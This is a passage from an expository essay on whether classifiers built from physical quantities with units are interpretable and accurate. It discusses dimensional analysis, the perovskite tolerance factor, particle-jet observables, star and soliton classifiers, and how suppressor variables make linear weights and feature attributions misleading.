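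Features such as a missing date, having siblings or receiving food aid have no unit, so requiring every feature to be a physical quantity would exclude most of what social workers reason about. Having a unit also doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful. Doctors who used a model to predict complications after heart surgery found an average heart rate less helpful than the original readings, even though both are in beats per minute. Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, reports the opposite preference among learning scientists. They wanted counts, such as the number of forum posts a student made, merged into broader features such as "participation", which has no natural unit.

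Zytek and colleagues advise reversing the scaling of standardised features before showing an explanation to users, unless a value's relative position is what matters. In a dataset about forests, for example, scaling had turned an elevation of 3,179 metres into 0.784. They also suggest squaring a feature that developers had replaced with its square root, and dividing elevations into zones such as "foothills" and "subalpine" instead of bands of equal width. Reversing the standardisation of a linear formula loses nothing, because the function stays the same. Merging features is riskier because, as Zytek and colleagues warn, a developer could hide a model's use of race by including it in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

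A feature's readable name can also suggest more than its value supports. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) propose a way to summarise a patient's diagnosis codes, of which one widely used system has about 70,000. Each feature is named after a group of diagnoses, such as respiratory failure. Its value depends on how closely the patient's codes resemble a representative code for that group, according to a separate model trained on descriptions of diseases. A patient can therefore score well above zero on respiratory failure without having had it. Vatiwutipong and colleagues caution that the value is neither the probability of belonging to the group nor a measure of severity, so a doctor who read "respiratory failure: 0.7" as either would be mistaken. They describe their features as readable, which seems fair. Because there is no widely accepted way to measure how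 interpretable a feature is, they used five of Zytek's properties as a checklist and judged each representation of the codes on a three-level scale.

### Units and dimensional analysis

Physicists sort quantities by dimension, such as length, time, mass or pressure. A unit is an agreed amount of some dimension, so metres and feet are both units of length. Dimensional analysis means checking or constructing formulas by keeping track of dimensions. Its main rule is that we may only add or compare quantities of the same dimension. We can multiply and divide any quantities, but the result may have a new dimension, as when distance divided by time gives speed.

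The risk formula follows this rule because its weights have units too. The weight for age is 0.08 per year, and multiplying it by 60 years gives 4.8, a pure number. The weight for pressure is 0.03 per mmHg, and multiplying it by 150 mmHg gives 4.5, also a pure number, so we can add the two. If the hospital recorded pressure in kilopascals, the weight would be 0.225 per kilopascal and the patient's pressure would be 20 kilopascals, so the product would still be 4.5.

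The same rule would have prevented anyone from constructing u from the original features, since it makes no sense to add 60 years to 150 mmHg. Standardisation turns both into pure numbers, which a developer can add even if the sum doesn't measure anything in particular.

In *Physics-informed features in supervised machine learning*, Lampani, Guastavino and colleagues (2025) complain that standardising features ignores their physical meaning and the relationships between them. They propose combining the original measurements into "physics-informed features" that all have the same dimension as the quantity the model predicts. For example, if the model predicts an energy from a mass m, a speed v and another energy E, the features could include mv², E and m²v⁴/E, which are all energies. The model is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights are pure numbers.

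They first list the dimensions of the measurements and choose combinations of measurements that have the right dimension. They standardise these combinations to avoid numerical problems, train a linear model, and rank the features by the size of their weights. They then add features in that order until the error stops changing much. Finally, they convert the weights back to the original scale, as Zytek and colleagues recommend.

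Lampani and colleagues first tried this on simulated data from Bernoulli's equation, which describes the steady flow of an ideal fluid. The equation adds the fluid's static pressure, half its density times its speed squared, and the pressure due to its height. They used seven measurements to build seven features in pascals, the standard unit of pressure. When they added 10% noise to the data, the model trained on these features had an average error of 0.067, compared with 0.179 for a model trained on the standardised measurements. The weights for the equation's three terms came out as 0.998, 0.500 and 1.005, close to the true values of 1, 0.5 and 1, so a physicist could read the trained model as a law of nature.

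This was a favourable test because the seven available features included the three correct terms. In a second simulation, the model predicted how quickly pulsars (rotating neutron stars) lose energy. Removing the correct term made the predictions much worse, though they were still better than those from standardised measurements.

They also tried to forecast solar flares from real observations. They combined nine magnetic measurements into eight features with the dimension of energy, and accuracy on 282 test cases rose from 79.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the larger of the two classes, which made up 237 of the cases, would have been right 84% of the time. Correct answers rose from 187 to 210 in the larger class but fell from 36 to 34 out of 45 in the smaller one. The most predictive feature was magnetic flux multiplied by electric current. Lampani and colleagues connect this product to magnetic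 helicity, a measure of how twisted a magnetic field is. Other researchers had already studied helicity as a sign of how much energy a region of the Sun has stored. The ranking therefore suggests a plausible mechanism, though the gain in accuracy was modest.

A feature can have the right dimension without being a recognisable quantity. One of the seven features in the fluid experiment was density times area times gravitational acceleration, divided by height. Its unit is the pascal, but it isn't the pressure of anything familiar. Body mass index has the odd unit of kilograms per square metre, yet doctors know from long use what a value of 35 means. The demand for "a real quantity with a unit" therefore combines two requirements, that the feature has a suitable unit and that people recognise what it measures, and dimensional analysis can check only the first. The method also needs a target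 that has a dimension. Solar flares release energy, which has one, but a disease does not, so a doctor could not use this method to choose which combinations of age and blood pressure to try.

### Does the feature's role have to make sense?

The most demanding version of the criterion concerns how the classifier uses its features. Sharma and colleagues set two conditions for interpreting a linear model's weights physically. The weights should stay roughly the same when the model is trained on a new sample from the same source. Their signs and sizes should also make physical sense, so that two features with similar physical content have similar weights. They found that two closely related averages of atomic mass received weights of opposite sign, so using familiar physical quantities as features does not guarantee physically meaningful weights. Rudin gives an example of the same kind of requirement,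 that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises.

Such conditions are useful for checking a classifier, but making them part of the definition of "interpretable" would exclude some classifiers that people can understand. The hospital classifier that linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia would not count as interpretable, even though researchers found the problem by reading it. Similarly, the expert who objected to the missing birth dates must have understood that feature, because a person has to understand a feature before they can find its role implausible.

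The condition could also rule out discoveries. Zytek and colleagues warn that if developers allow only features that already seem meaningful to people, the model can't find unexpected patterns, some of which might be valuable to science. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give an example in which software fits a formula to gravitational data and finds that the potential energy of two masses M and m at a distance r is:

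V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The formula's first term comes from Newton's law of gravity, in which G is a constant. Someone who knew only that law would not expect the second term. They would have to decide whether the software had chosen a needlessly complicated formula, whether to trust it less, or whether Newton's law was incomplete. Einstein's theory adds a term of this form for orbiting bodies, so rejecting the formula because it conflicted with accepted physics would have been a mistake.

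Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do with a surprising result, because people can easily rationalise whatever they find. They add that an unsurprising result confirms only that the model is consistent with prior expectations, which may be wrong.

### Keeping domain knowledge out of the definition

Gambhir and colleagues go further and separate physical content from interpretability altogether. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge in the relevant science. Rudin uses "explainable" differently, to refer to building a second model to explain a black box.

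They describe interpretability as "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether G has its real value, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, or is 1, because the form of the law is the same. By this definition, the three forms of the risk classifier are about equally interpretable, since each is a constant plus two weighted features, but they differ in explainability. A doctor can compare "0.03 per mmHg" directly with what she knows about blood pressure, but she would have to undo the mixing before she could do the same with "0.99 per unit of u".

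In this account, explainability requires some interpretability, because nobody can connect part of a model with physics before working out what that part does. But a model can be interpretable without being explainable. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with short formulas fitted to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape. The parameters of one popular formula are a length and a density, so readable names and proper units are not enough for explainability in this sense. This kind of explainability is closest to the demand that a feature's role fit known facts or laws.

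Gambhir and colleagues think physical content matters. They argue that almost every scientific use of a model requires some explainability, but that a high degree of interpretability is sometimes unnecessary. For example, if a neural network is only a faster substitute for an existing simulation, physicists may not need to follow its calculations, but they do need to know under what physical conditions it becomes unreliable.

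Others include domain knowledge in their definition of interpretability. Leblanc calls interpretability domain-specific, arguing that a model's inputs and output are part of its decision process. Zytek and colleagues say that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are uninterpretable. Wetzel and colleagues define interpretation as translating what a model has learned into everyday or specialist language that people understand.

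Much of this disagreement is about words. Everyone involved could accept that the rotated classifier has a simple structure and that a doctor would struggle to use it. But having two separate words makes it easier to say what has gone wrong. Converting the rotated classifier back to years and mmHg would be enough to fix it, without removing features or shortening the formula.

But the two properties are hard to separate fully. Gambhir and colleagues say that people approximate an interpretable model partly by giving its components a meaning, and their own example, calling G the "strength of gravity", comes from physics. Similarly, a doctor expects the risk formula to give a high score to an 80-year-old with a pressure of 180 mmHg because she knows that both values are high. If she learns only that the patient has u = 3.89 and v = 0.35, she can still calculate the score of 3.4, but she can't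 picture the patient or tell whether the result is reasonable. If anticipating a model's behaviour depends on this kind of knowledge, then interpretability depends partly on the domain, even under a definition meant to leave the domain out.

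## Can accurate classifiers be built from physical quantities?

Requiring a classifier to use physical quantities could make it less accurate. Wetzel and colleagues describe the usual expectation that simple models are easy to understand but capture only simple relationships, while neural networks solve harder problems in ways that are difficult to follow.

Building a classifier from physical quantities can lower its accuracy in two separate ways. Reducing raw data to a few named quantities may discard information that the classes depend on. For people to be able to read the whole classifier, it must also combine those quantities in a simple way, which may leave out real patterns. Researchers in several sciences have built classifiers that let us estimate these losses, although some of their comparisons favour one side.

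### A formula for perovskite crystals

A perovskite is a crystal with the formula ABX₃, in which A and B are positive ions and X is a negative ion such as oxygen or chlorine. Each B ion sits inside an octahedron of six X ions, the octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ions fill the gaps. Perovskites are useful in solar cells and catalysts, so chemists want to know whether a combination of elements will form one before they try to make it. For over 90 years they have used Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, which needs only the radii of the three ions:

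t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 × (r_B + r_X))

The formula comes from geometry. If the ions were spheres that just touched in the ideal structure, the distance from A to X would be √2 times the distance from B to X, and t would equal 1.

Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, tested t on 576 compounds whose structures were known from experiments. Even with the best range for this dataset, from 0.825 to 1.059, it classified only 74% correctly. They proposed a replacement:

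τ = r_X/r_B − n_A × (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

Here n_A is the charge of the A ion, and a compound is predicted to be a perovskite if τ is below 4.18. This rule classified 92% of the compounds correctly. Both t and τ correctly identified 94% of the perovskites, but t correctly ruled out only 49% of the other compounds, compared with 89% for τ.

We can try both on calcium titanate, CaTiO₃, the mineral that gave perovskites their name. The standard radii are 1.34 ångströms for calcium, 0.605 for titanium and 1.40 for oxygen (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and calcium has a charge of 2.

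| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen radius over titanium radius | 1.40 / 0.605 | 2.31 |
| Calcium radius over titanium radius | 1.34 / 0.605 | 2.21 |
| That ratio divided by its logarithm | 2.21 / 0.795 | 2.79 |
| Second part of the formula | −2 × (2 − 2.79) | 1.57 |
| τ | 2.31 + 1.57 | 3.88 |

Since 3.88 is below 4.18, τ correctly predicts a perovskite, as does Goldschmidt's factor, t = 0.97. The two factors disagree about NaBeCl₃, which is not a perovskite but has nearly the same t as the perovskite LaAlO₃, about 1.0. When Bartel and colleagues converted τ into a probability of being a perovskite, LaAlO₃ scored above 97% and NaBeCl₃ below 10%. The beryllium ion is too small to hold six chloride ions apart, and its small size makes r_X/r_B large.

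If we measured the radii in nanometres, each would be a tenth as large, but their ratios would be the same and τ would still be 3.88. The units cancel, so τ has no unit even though it is calculated from lengths and a charge. A rule that every feature must have a unit would allow the three radii but exclude τ, the most useful way to combine them. Standardised features have no units either, but a standardised age depends on the other patients in the dataset, while the ratio of two ions' radii depends only on the ions.

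Parts of τ also make physical sense. As r_A approaches r_B, the logarithm approaches zero and τ becomes very large. This fits the requirement that A and B occupy sites of different sizes. Bartel and colleagues call the role of the charge "more difficult to parse". Unlike t, τ as a whole doesn't follow from a geometric argument.

### How the search found it

Bartel and colleagues found τ with a program called SISSO. They gave it nine inputs, which were the charges and radii of the three ions and the ratios between the radii. The program combined these using operations such as subtraction, division and logarithms, then combined the results again, for three rounds in all, producing about three billion candidate formulas. It ranked the formulas by how little the values for perovskites overlapped with those for other compounds, and kept the best 100,000. The researchers then fitted a small decision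 tree to each remaining formula to find the best threshold, and chose the most accurate classifier, τ, which had ranked 14,467th by overlap.

Picking the best of three billion formulas with 460 training compounds could easily produce one that fits by chance. τ's 94% accuracy on the 116 compounds set aside for testing is better evidence than its fit to the training data. Its reported 91% accuracy on 918 compounds with two different B ions is less impressive, because 868 of them are perovskites and labeling every compound a perovskite would have been right 95% of the time.

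Extra physical inputs didn't help much. When the researchers gave the program electronegativities, ionisation energies and another kind of radius, the best formula reached 90% accuracy. Adding a second formula alongside τ raised accuracy from 92% to 95%, but they kept τ alone because it was simpler and gave meaningful probabilities. Both formulas used the same kinds of physical quantities, so the researchers gave up the extra accuracy for a simpler form.

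Researchers still use τ. *Outstanding figure of merit at high temperature* (2025) applies it to three proposed compounds with two different B ions. One has t = 1.075, just outside the range that worked best for Bartel and colleagues, but its τ of 3.85 predicts a perovskite. But in *A High-Throughput Computational Dataset of Halide Perovskite Alloys* (2023), hundreds of compositions satisfied the tolerance-factor conditions, yet quantum-mechanical calculations predicted that they would decompose into other compounds. The paper concludes that passing such tests may be necessary for a stable perovskite but is not sufficient. The calculations can also be wrong. Bartel and colleagues note that CaZrO₃ looks unstable if one calculates only its ideal cubic structure, although it forms a stable perovskite with a distorted structure.

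### Translating a neural network into observables

Bartel and colleagues started from physical quantities. Researchers can also train a neural network on raw data and then look for physical quantities that reproduce its decisions.

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, built an accurate classifier from physical quantities for particle jets, the narrow sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A fast-moving W boson, a heavy particle, can decay into two quarks whose sprays merge into a single jet with two cores. An ordinary quark or gluon usually makes a jet with one core. To tell the two kinds of jet apart, physicists have designed "observables", quantities they compute from the particles in a jet. The most informative is the jet's mass, which for W bosons clusters around the boson's own mass of 80.4 GeV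 (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass).

On simulated jets, a neural network given each jet as a 32 × 32 image was slightly more accurate than a small network given six standard observables (0.9531 versus 0.9504). Accuracy here means the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen W jet higher than a randomly chosen ordinary jet. Faucett and colleagues wanted to know what information the six observables were missing.

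Two classifiers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so they needed a measure of whether two classifiers make the same decisions. They called it average decision ordering. Suppose the image network gives a W jet a score of 0.9 and an ordinary jet 0.4, and another classifier gives them 12 and 7. Both put the W jet higher, so the pair counts as 1. If the other classifier had given them 7 and 12, the pair would count as 0. The measure is the average over all such pairs:

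average decision ordering = share of (W jet, ordinary jet) pairs that both classifiers put in the same order

A value of 1 means the classifiers always agree on the order, and 0.5 means their orderings are unrelated. Only the order matters, because a classifier's decisions depend on which jets score above a threshold, whatever scale the scores are on.

The new observables were chosen from a list of 7,545 "energy flow polynomials", based on *Energy flow polynomials* by Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017). Each polynomial takes groups of particles in the jet, multiplies their shares of the momentum and the angles between them, and adds up the results. Some are complicated, but the simplest just counts the particles.

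Faucett and colleagues first collected the pairs of jets that the image network ordered differently from the small network trained on the six observables. They then searched for the polynomial whose ordering of those pairs most often matched the image network's, added it to the six observables, and retrained the small network.

Adding a single new observable raised accuracy from 0.9504 to 0.9528, within the margin of error of the image network's 0.9531. This polynomial gives extra weight to energetic particles and is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three directions, so it measures how far a jet departs from having two clean cores. Physicists had overlooked observables of this kind for identifying W bosons. Adding the plain particle count instead raised accuracy to 0.9525, so a physicist who found the polynomial hard to picture could use the count with almost no loss of accuracy.

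Yet the new classifier does not fully explain the image network, because the two order about 3% of pairs differently (their average decision ordering was 0.971). This is a milder case of Rudin's objection that a simpler model imitating a black box must differ from it somewhere. The new classifier is as accurate as the network and can replace it, but anyone using it to understand the network has to allow for the difference.

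However, the network was useful for finding the observables. Faucett and colleagues started with only the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam, used the image network to guide the search for more observables, and matched the network after adding seven polynomials. When they guided the search with the correct labels instead, accuracy stalled at 0.951. That search kept returning to pairs that even the best possible classifier would get wrong.

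Like τ, the polynomials have no units, because they consist of angles and shares of momentum. They could not identify a mass of 80.4 GeV on their own, so the classifier had to keep at least one quantity with a unit. Physicists can study and calibrate each input separately, but they can't work out the final score by hand because a small neural network still combines the observables.

The method needs a list of candidates that already contains the missing quantity, and Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate choosing that list. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022) applies the same search to jets in which some particles would escape detection. The models that used the raw particles again classified best, and the search was meant to find the observables physicists still lacked.

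### Twelve quantities for classifying stars

In the jet study, the classifiers differed in both their inputs and their form. Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, gave several classifiers the same physical inputs, which makes it easier to see how a simple form affects accuracy. The task was to sort 18,000 stars of varying brightness, observed by the Gaia space telescope, into six classes. The inputs were 12 named quantities, such as the period of the variation in days, the size of the variation and the star's colour. One of these quantities had no value for any star, so the classifiers effectively used 11.

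| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | 95.8% |
| Yin's main network | 94.4% |
| Logistic regression | 91.7% |

Yin's main network is a concept bottleneck model, which forces every prediction to pass through named quantities. Yin attributes the 5.4-point gap between it and the random forest to this constraint, but the table doesn't support that, because the forest also received only the 12 named quantities. Yin argues that a forest may combine them in ways that have no name, but the network does that too, in layers of 64 and 32 units. An ordinary neural network without the constraint reached 95.8%, so most of the gap is between neural networks and forests. Yin also credits the network with letting an astronomer correct one quantity and see the new prediction, but an astronomer can do the same with a forest by changing the input and running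 it again.

The logistic regression is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier readable, because a person can work through it by hand. It was about eight points less accurate than the forest. Using only physical quantities seems to have reduced accuracy hardly at all, since a classifier with access to any other data could have gained at most another 0.2 points.

But the forest's 99.8% probably overstates its performance. For three of the six classes, the labels treated as correct came from Gaia's own classifier, which is also a random forest, so Yin's forest was partly reproducing another forest's decisions. Every star in these classes also lacked three of the quantities, which describe the shape of its brightness curve. Yin filled the gaps with constants, which a classifier could use to recognise the classes. When Yin replaced the constants with random values,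 the main network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.2%. Yin reports no such test for the forest, which could have used the constants more easily because its trees split the data at exact values.

Yin also tested the forest and the main network on stars from another survey, OGLE, and both did much worse. The forest's accuracy was 43.8% and the main network's was 17.5%, when guessing would have given 16.7%. After further training on some of the new stars, the forest reached 96.3% but the network only 53.3%. Because the inputs had names, Yin could compare them one by one between the surveys. The periods had similar distributions, but "period significance" didn't, partly because the two datasets used different formulas for it. A quantity with a readable name can still mean something different in new data, but the name makes the mismatch easier to find. When Yin replaced the three most mismatched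 quantities, the network's accuracy stayed near 17%.

### Fitted features against raw images

Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, trained classifiers on physical quantities and on raw data to compare their accuracy. They used images of Bose–Einstein condensates, which are clouds of atoms so cold that a single quantum wave can describe them. Disturbances in these clouds show up as dark stripes, and the classifiers had to decide whether a stripe was a full soliton (a wave that keeps its shape as it travels), a partial one, or a vortex.

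To get the physical features, they fitted a curve to the density of the top and bottom halves of each cloud. The fit gives the depth, width and position of the dip and the height of its shoulders. They then trained an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and, optionally, from a few pairs of features. A physicist can plot each contribution to see, for instance, how the "vortex" score changes as the dip gets deeper. For comparison, they trained two neural networks directly on the images.

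| Classifier | Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Fitted features | 92.2% |
| Additive model, with extra vortex examples | Fitted features | 94.3% |
| Simple neural network (average of 10 runs) | Images | 78.3% |
| Specialised neural network (best run) | Images | 87.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The first test of the additive model had 13 vortices and the later ones had 27, so misclassifying a single vortex could change the result by one to three points. That is enough to explain the gain from the extra examples, but not the gap between the additive model and the networks.

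Spielman and Zwolak conclude that accuracy and explainability need not conflict. That may well be true, but their comparison strongly favoured the fitted features. *Dark solitons in Bose-Einstein condensates* (2022), which describes the dataset, reports that the labels for these types of disturbance came from applying thresholds to fitted parameters of the same kind. *Combining machine learning with physics* (2021) explains that people chose the thresholds by examining the data. The additive model therefore received nearly the same numbers that had determined the labels, while the networks had to infer them from pixels. A fairer test would use labels from experts who had looked only at the images.

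The additive model's readability was still useful. Its plots showed that the position of the dip hardly mattered, as physicists would expect, and that a deep dip in the top half counted strongly towards "partial soliton". The second pattern arose because the researchers had simplified the task by flipping every image of a bottom partial soliton to look like a top one. Anyone using the classifier on unflipped images would need to know this, and the plots make it visible.

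An earlier medical study, *Interpretability of Input Representations for Gait Classification* (Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues, 2020), compared three ways of describing the same movements. The researchers used body sensors to record the walking of 27 healthy people and 20 patients who had recently had a hip replacement. From the recordings they calculated hip, knee and ankle angles and pelvic motion, and trained classifiers to recognise the patients.

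| Description of each stride | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Features that software generated automatically | 100% |
| Simple statistics, such as the range of motion of a joint | 97.38% |
| The complete curves of the angles over time | 95.88% |

The simple statistics are close to how physiotherapists already describe walking, but many of the automatic features are not. One of the most influential was whether the standard deviation of the knee angle exceeded a certain multiple of its range. Dindorf and colleagues doubt that such features are useful in a clinic, even though using them gave the best accuracy.

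The differences in accuracy are too small to support firm conclusions. The tests covered 800 strides, 20 from each of 40 people, so 97.38% means 21 mistakes and 95.88% means 33. Strides by the same person are similar, and one or two people with an unusual walk could account for all 21 mistakes. The patients were also 33 years older on average than the healthy group. Dindorf and colleagues acknowledge that age may have influenced the results, and a classifier that partly distinguished older people from younger ones would have appeared just as accurate.

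### When does the accuracy cost vanish?

Features computed from raw data cannot contain more information about the class than the raw data do. Given enough examples and a good training method, a classifier that uses the raw data should therefore do at least as well as one that uses the features. Physical features are most likely to do better when examples are scarce, because they supply knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn. Spielman and Zwolak had about 3,000 suitable images, only 66 of them of vortices, and expect that the networks would improve with much more data. With five million simulated collisions, the image network used by Faucett and colleagues learned something that the six standard observables missed.

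With plenty of data, classifiers built from physical quantities lose no accuracy if people can find quantities that carry the information the classes depend on. For W bosons, adding one observable was enough. When nobody knows what is missing, the classifier remains less accurate, and a neural network trained on the raw data helps show by how much. A formula can also lose accuracy by combining its quantities poorly. Goldschmidt's t uses the same radii as τ, and Bartel and colleagues gained 18 points of accuracy with τ mainly by combining them better.

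It is harder to keep a classifier accurate when it must have a simple form. Restricting the star classifier to a weighted sum lowered its accuracy by about eight points, and using one perovskite formula instead of two lowered accuracy by three. Whether a simpler form is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the reader needs. An astronomer who wants to check whether a classifier's input measurements are sound can do that with the random forest and keep its accuracy. A chemist who wants to see why a compound fails, and which ion to replace, has good reason to prefer τ.

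## Can an explanation in physical units still mislead?

A classifier can use only measured quantities in familiar units, classify every case correctly, and still give its readers a false idea of the world. An invented example with two thermometers shows how.

### A fault detector with two thermometers

A factory wants to detect faulty machines. A healthy machine is as warm as the air around it, and a fault makes it 10 °C warmer. The ambient temperature, meaning that of the surrounding air, varies evenly between 10 and 30 °C and has nothing to do with faults. Half the machines are faulty. The best rule is to report a fault whenever a machine is more than 5 °C warmer than the air, which we can write as a score that is positive for faulty machines:

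score = machine temperature − ambient temperature − 5

Ambient temperature gets a weight of −1, although half the machines are faulty on cold days and half on warm days. The rule has to include ambient temperature because a machine at 25 °C could be faulty on a 15 °C day but healthy on a 25 °C day.

| Readings available | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ambient temperature only | 50% |
| Machine temperature only | 75% |
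| Both | 100% |

Ambient temperature is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the class that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Here, it cancels the effect of the weather on the machine's temperature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports that researchers have defined suppressors in different and partly contradictory ways, and itself defines them through "colliders", variables that two others both influence. Machine temperature is a collider because both faults and the weather affect it. Once we know that a machine is at 25 °C, a cool day becomes evidence of a fault, even though cool days don't cause faults.

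A faulty machine at 25 °C on a 15 °C day has a score of 5. The average score is 0, because the average machine is at 25 °C and the average air at 20 °C. A feature attribution that multiplies each weight by the difference from the average gives 0 to machine temperature and +5 to ambient temperature. Every number is correct and in °C, but an engineer could easily conclude that the machine's own temperature is irrelevant and that cool weather damages machines.

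### Weights and activation patterns

The same thing can happen in any linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of features. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) addressed neuroscientists, who often take a large weight as a sign that a brain region is involved in a task. In one example, a sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get equally strong weights. In another example, the best classifier gives an uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

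Their general result provides a way to recover what readers usually want to know. A classifier works backwards, from measurements to the class. A forward model describes how the measurements arise, for instance how much a fault heats a machine. Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the score. For a classifier with a single score, the forward model gives each feature this number, called its activation pattern:

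activation pattern = covariance of the feature with the score / variance of the score

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. In the factory, the score is 5 for every faulty machine and −5 for every healthy one, so its variance is 25. Its covariance is 25 with machine temperature and 0 with ambient temperature. Dividing these by the variance gives activation patterns of 1 and 0, while the weights are 1 and −1. People can read weights as activation patterns only when the features are uncorrelated with one another, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

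Activation patterns can mislead too. If an engineer took the 0 to mean that the ambient thermometer was unnecessary and removed it, the detector's accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the widely accepted view that linear models are easy to interpret. Whether they do depends on what "interpret" means. Anyone can follow the fault detector's arithmetic and predict its output, so it remains interpretable in Lipton's sense and in Kim's. But its weights don't show which measurements carry information about faults.

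### The case for stating the problem first

Post hoc methods have the same difficulty. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven techniques that give importance to suppressors, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Common tests of faithfulness don't reveal the problem, because methods that give importance to suppressors also score well on them. One such test is to shuffle a feature's values and see whether errors increase. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that this test also gives importance to the suppressor. In the factory example, shuffling the ambient readings among the machines would raise the error rate from 0 to 28%.

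Haufe and colleagues propose a condition called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it assigns importance to a feature only when that feature is statistically associated with the class. They argue that people rely on this property, usually without saying so, when they use attributions to check a classifier against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

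Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a classifier may have to correct for age. If normal pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg a year, a classifier that adds 0.03 to the score per mmHg would subtract 0.015 per year of age. A doctor might then think that growing older protects people from the disease.

They blame researchers' practice of designing an explanation algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. In their view, Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so a feature counted as important just because LIME highlighted it. This is slightly unfair, since Ribeiro and colleagues did test whether LIME found the features that simple classifiers used. But that test assumes that people want to know which features a classifier uses, and often they want to know something else.

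Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method for that problem and check it by mathematical analysis and on artificial data with known right answers. Different users would need different methods. A regulator may ask whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a classifier relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features are safe to drop, but no current method can answer all three questions.

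Stating a problem formally can also show that the available data are not enough to solve it. For example, recommending the smallest real change that would reverse a decision generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observational data alone cannot provide.

### Faithful to the classifier, misleading about the world

One reply is that the weight of −1 describes the classifier correctly, because the score does fall by 1 if the ambient reading rises by 1 °C and the other reading stays the same. The weight is also useful to know. If the ambient thermometer read 10 °C too low, the detector would report every healthy machine as faulty, and an engineer could find the cause only by knowing that the detector uses that thermometer. On this view, the mistake is in the reader's inference about weather and faults.

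*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right attribution depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. The paper compares two kinds of Shapley values. One ignores correlations between features and credits only the features the model uses, while the other shares credit among correlated features.

For the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the first kind of Shapley value to choose the features. In the second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they recovered more of those genes with the second kind.

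Accounting for correlations doesn't remove the credit given to suppressors, though. For the faulty machine at 25 °C on a 15 °C day, the second kind of Shapley value gives 2.5 to each thermometer.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but they question what "uses" means. If the weather gets 5 °C warmer, both thermometers rise by 5 °C and the fault detector's score stays the same, so in that sense the score doesn't depend on the weather. Whether ambient temperature matters therefore depends on whether we imagine changing the reading, as a technician checking the sensors would, or the air, as someone investigating why machines break would.

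This matters more when the feature is sex or race. A hiring classifier with a non-zero weight for sex might favour men, or it might be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about image classifiers that respond to a watermark. Feature attributions alone cannot show whether such a classifier is using the watermark to predict the class, as Ribeiro's classifier used the snow behind the wolves, or cancelling it out as noise.

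For the fault detector, we can prevent the misunderstanding by restating the rule. Let "temperature rise" be the machine's temperature minus the ambient temperature:

report a fault if temperature rise > 5 °C

This is the same function, so it gives the same answer for every machine, but its only feature has a positive weight and is higher in faulty machines. For the machine at 25 °C on a 15 °C day, the rise is 10 °C and the average rise is 5 °C, so temperature rise gets an attribution of +5. An engineer would read this correctly without knowing about suppressors. In the medical example, "pressure above normal for the patient's age" would serve the same purpose. The explanation should still mention that the rise is calculated from two thermometers, so that engineers can trace a strange value to a broken sensor.

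Restating a rule like this requires understanding why the classifier subtracts one feature from another, and it works best when the weights match a recognisable quantity. If the ambient thermometer were imprecise, training would give it a weight closer to zero, perhaps −0.9, and "machine temperature minus 0.9 times ambient temperature" has no obvious name. Hundreds of features may be impossible to group into quantities that people recognise.

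### When features carry the same information

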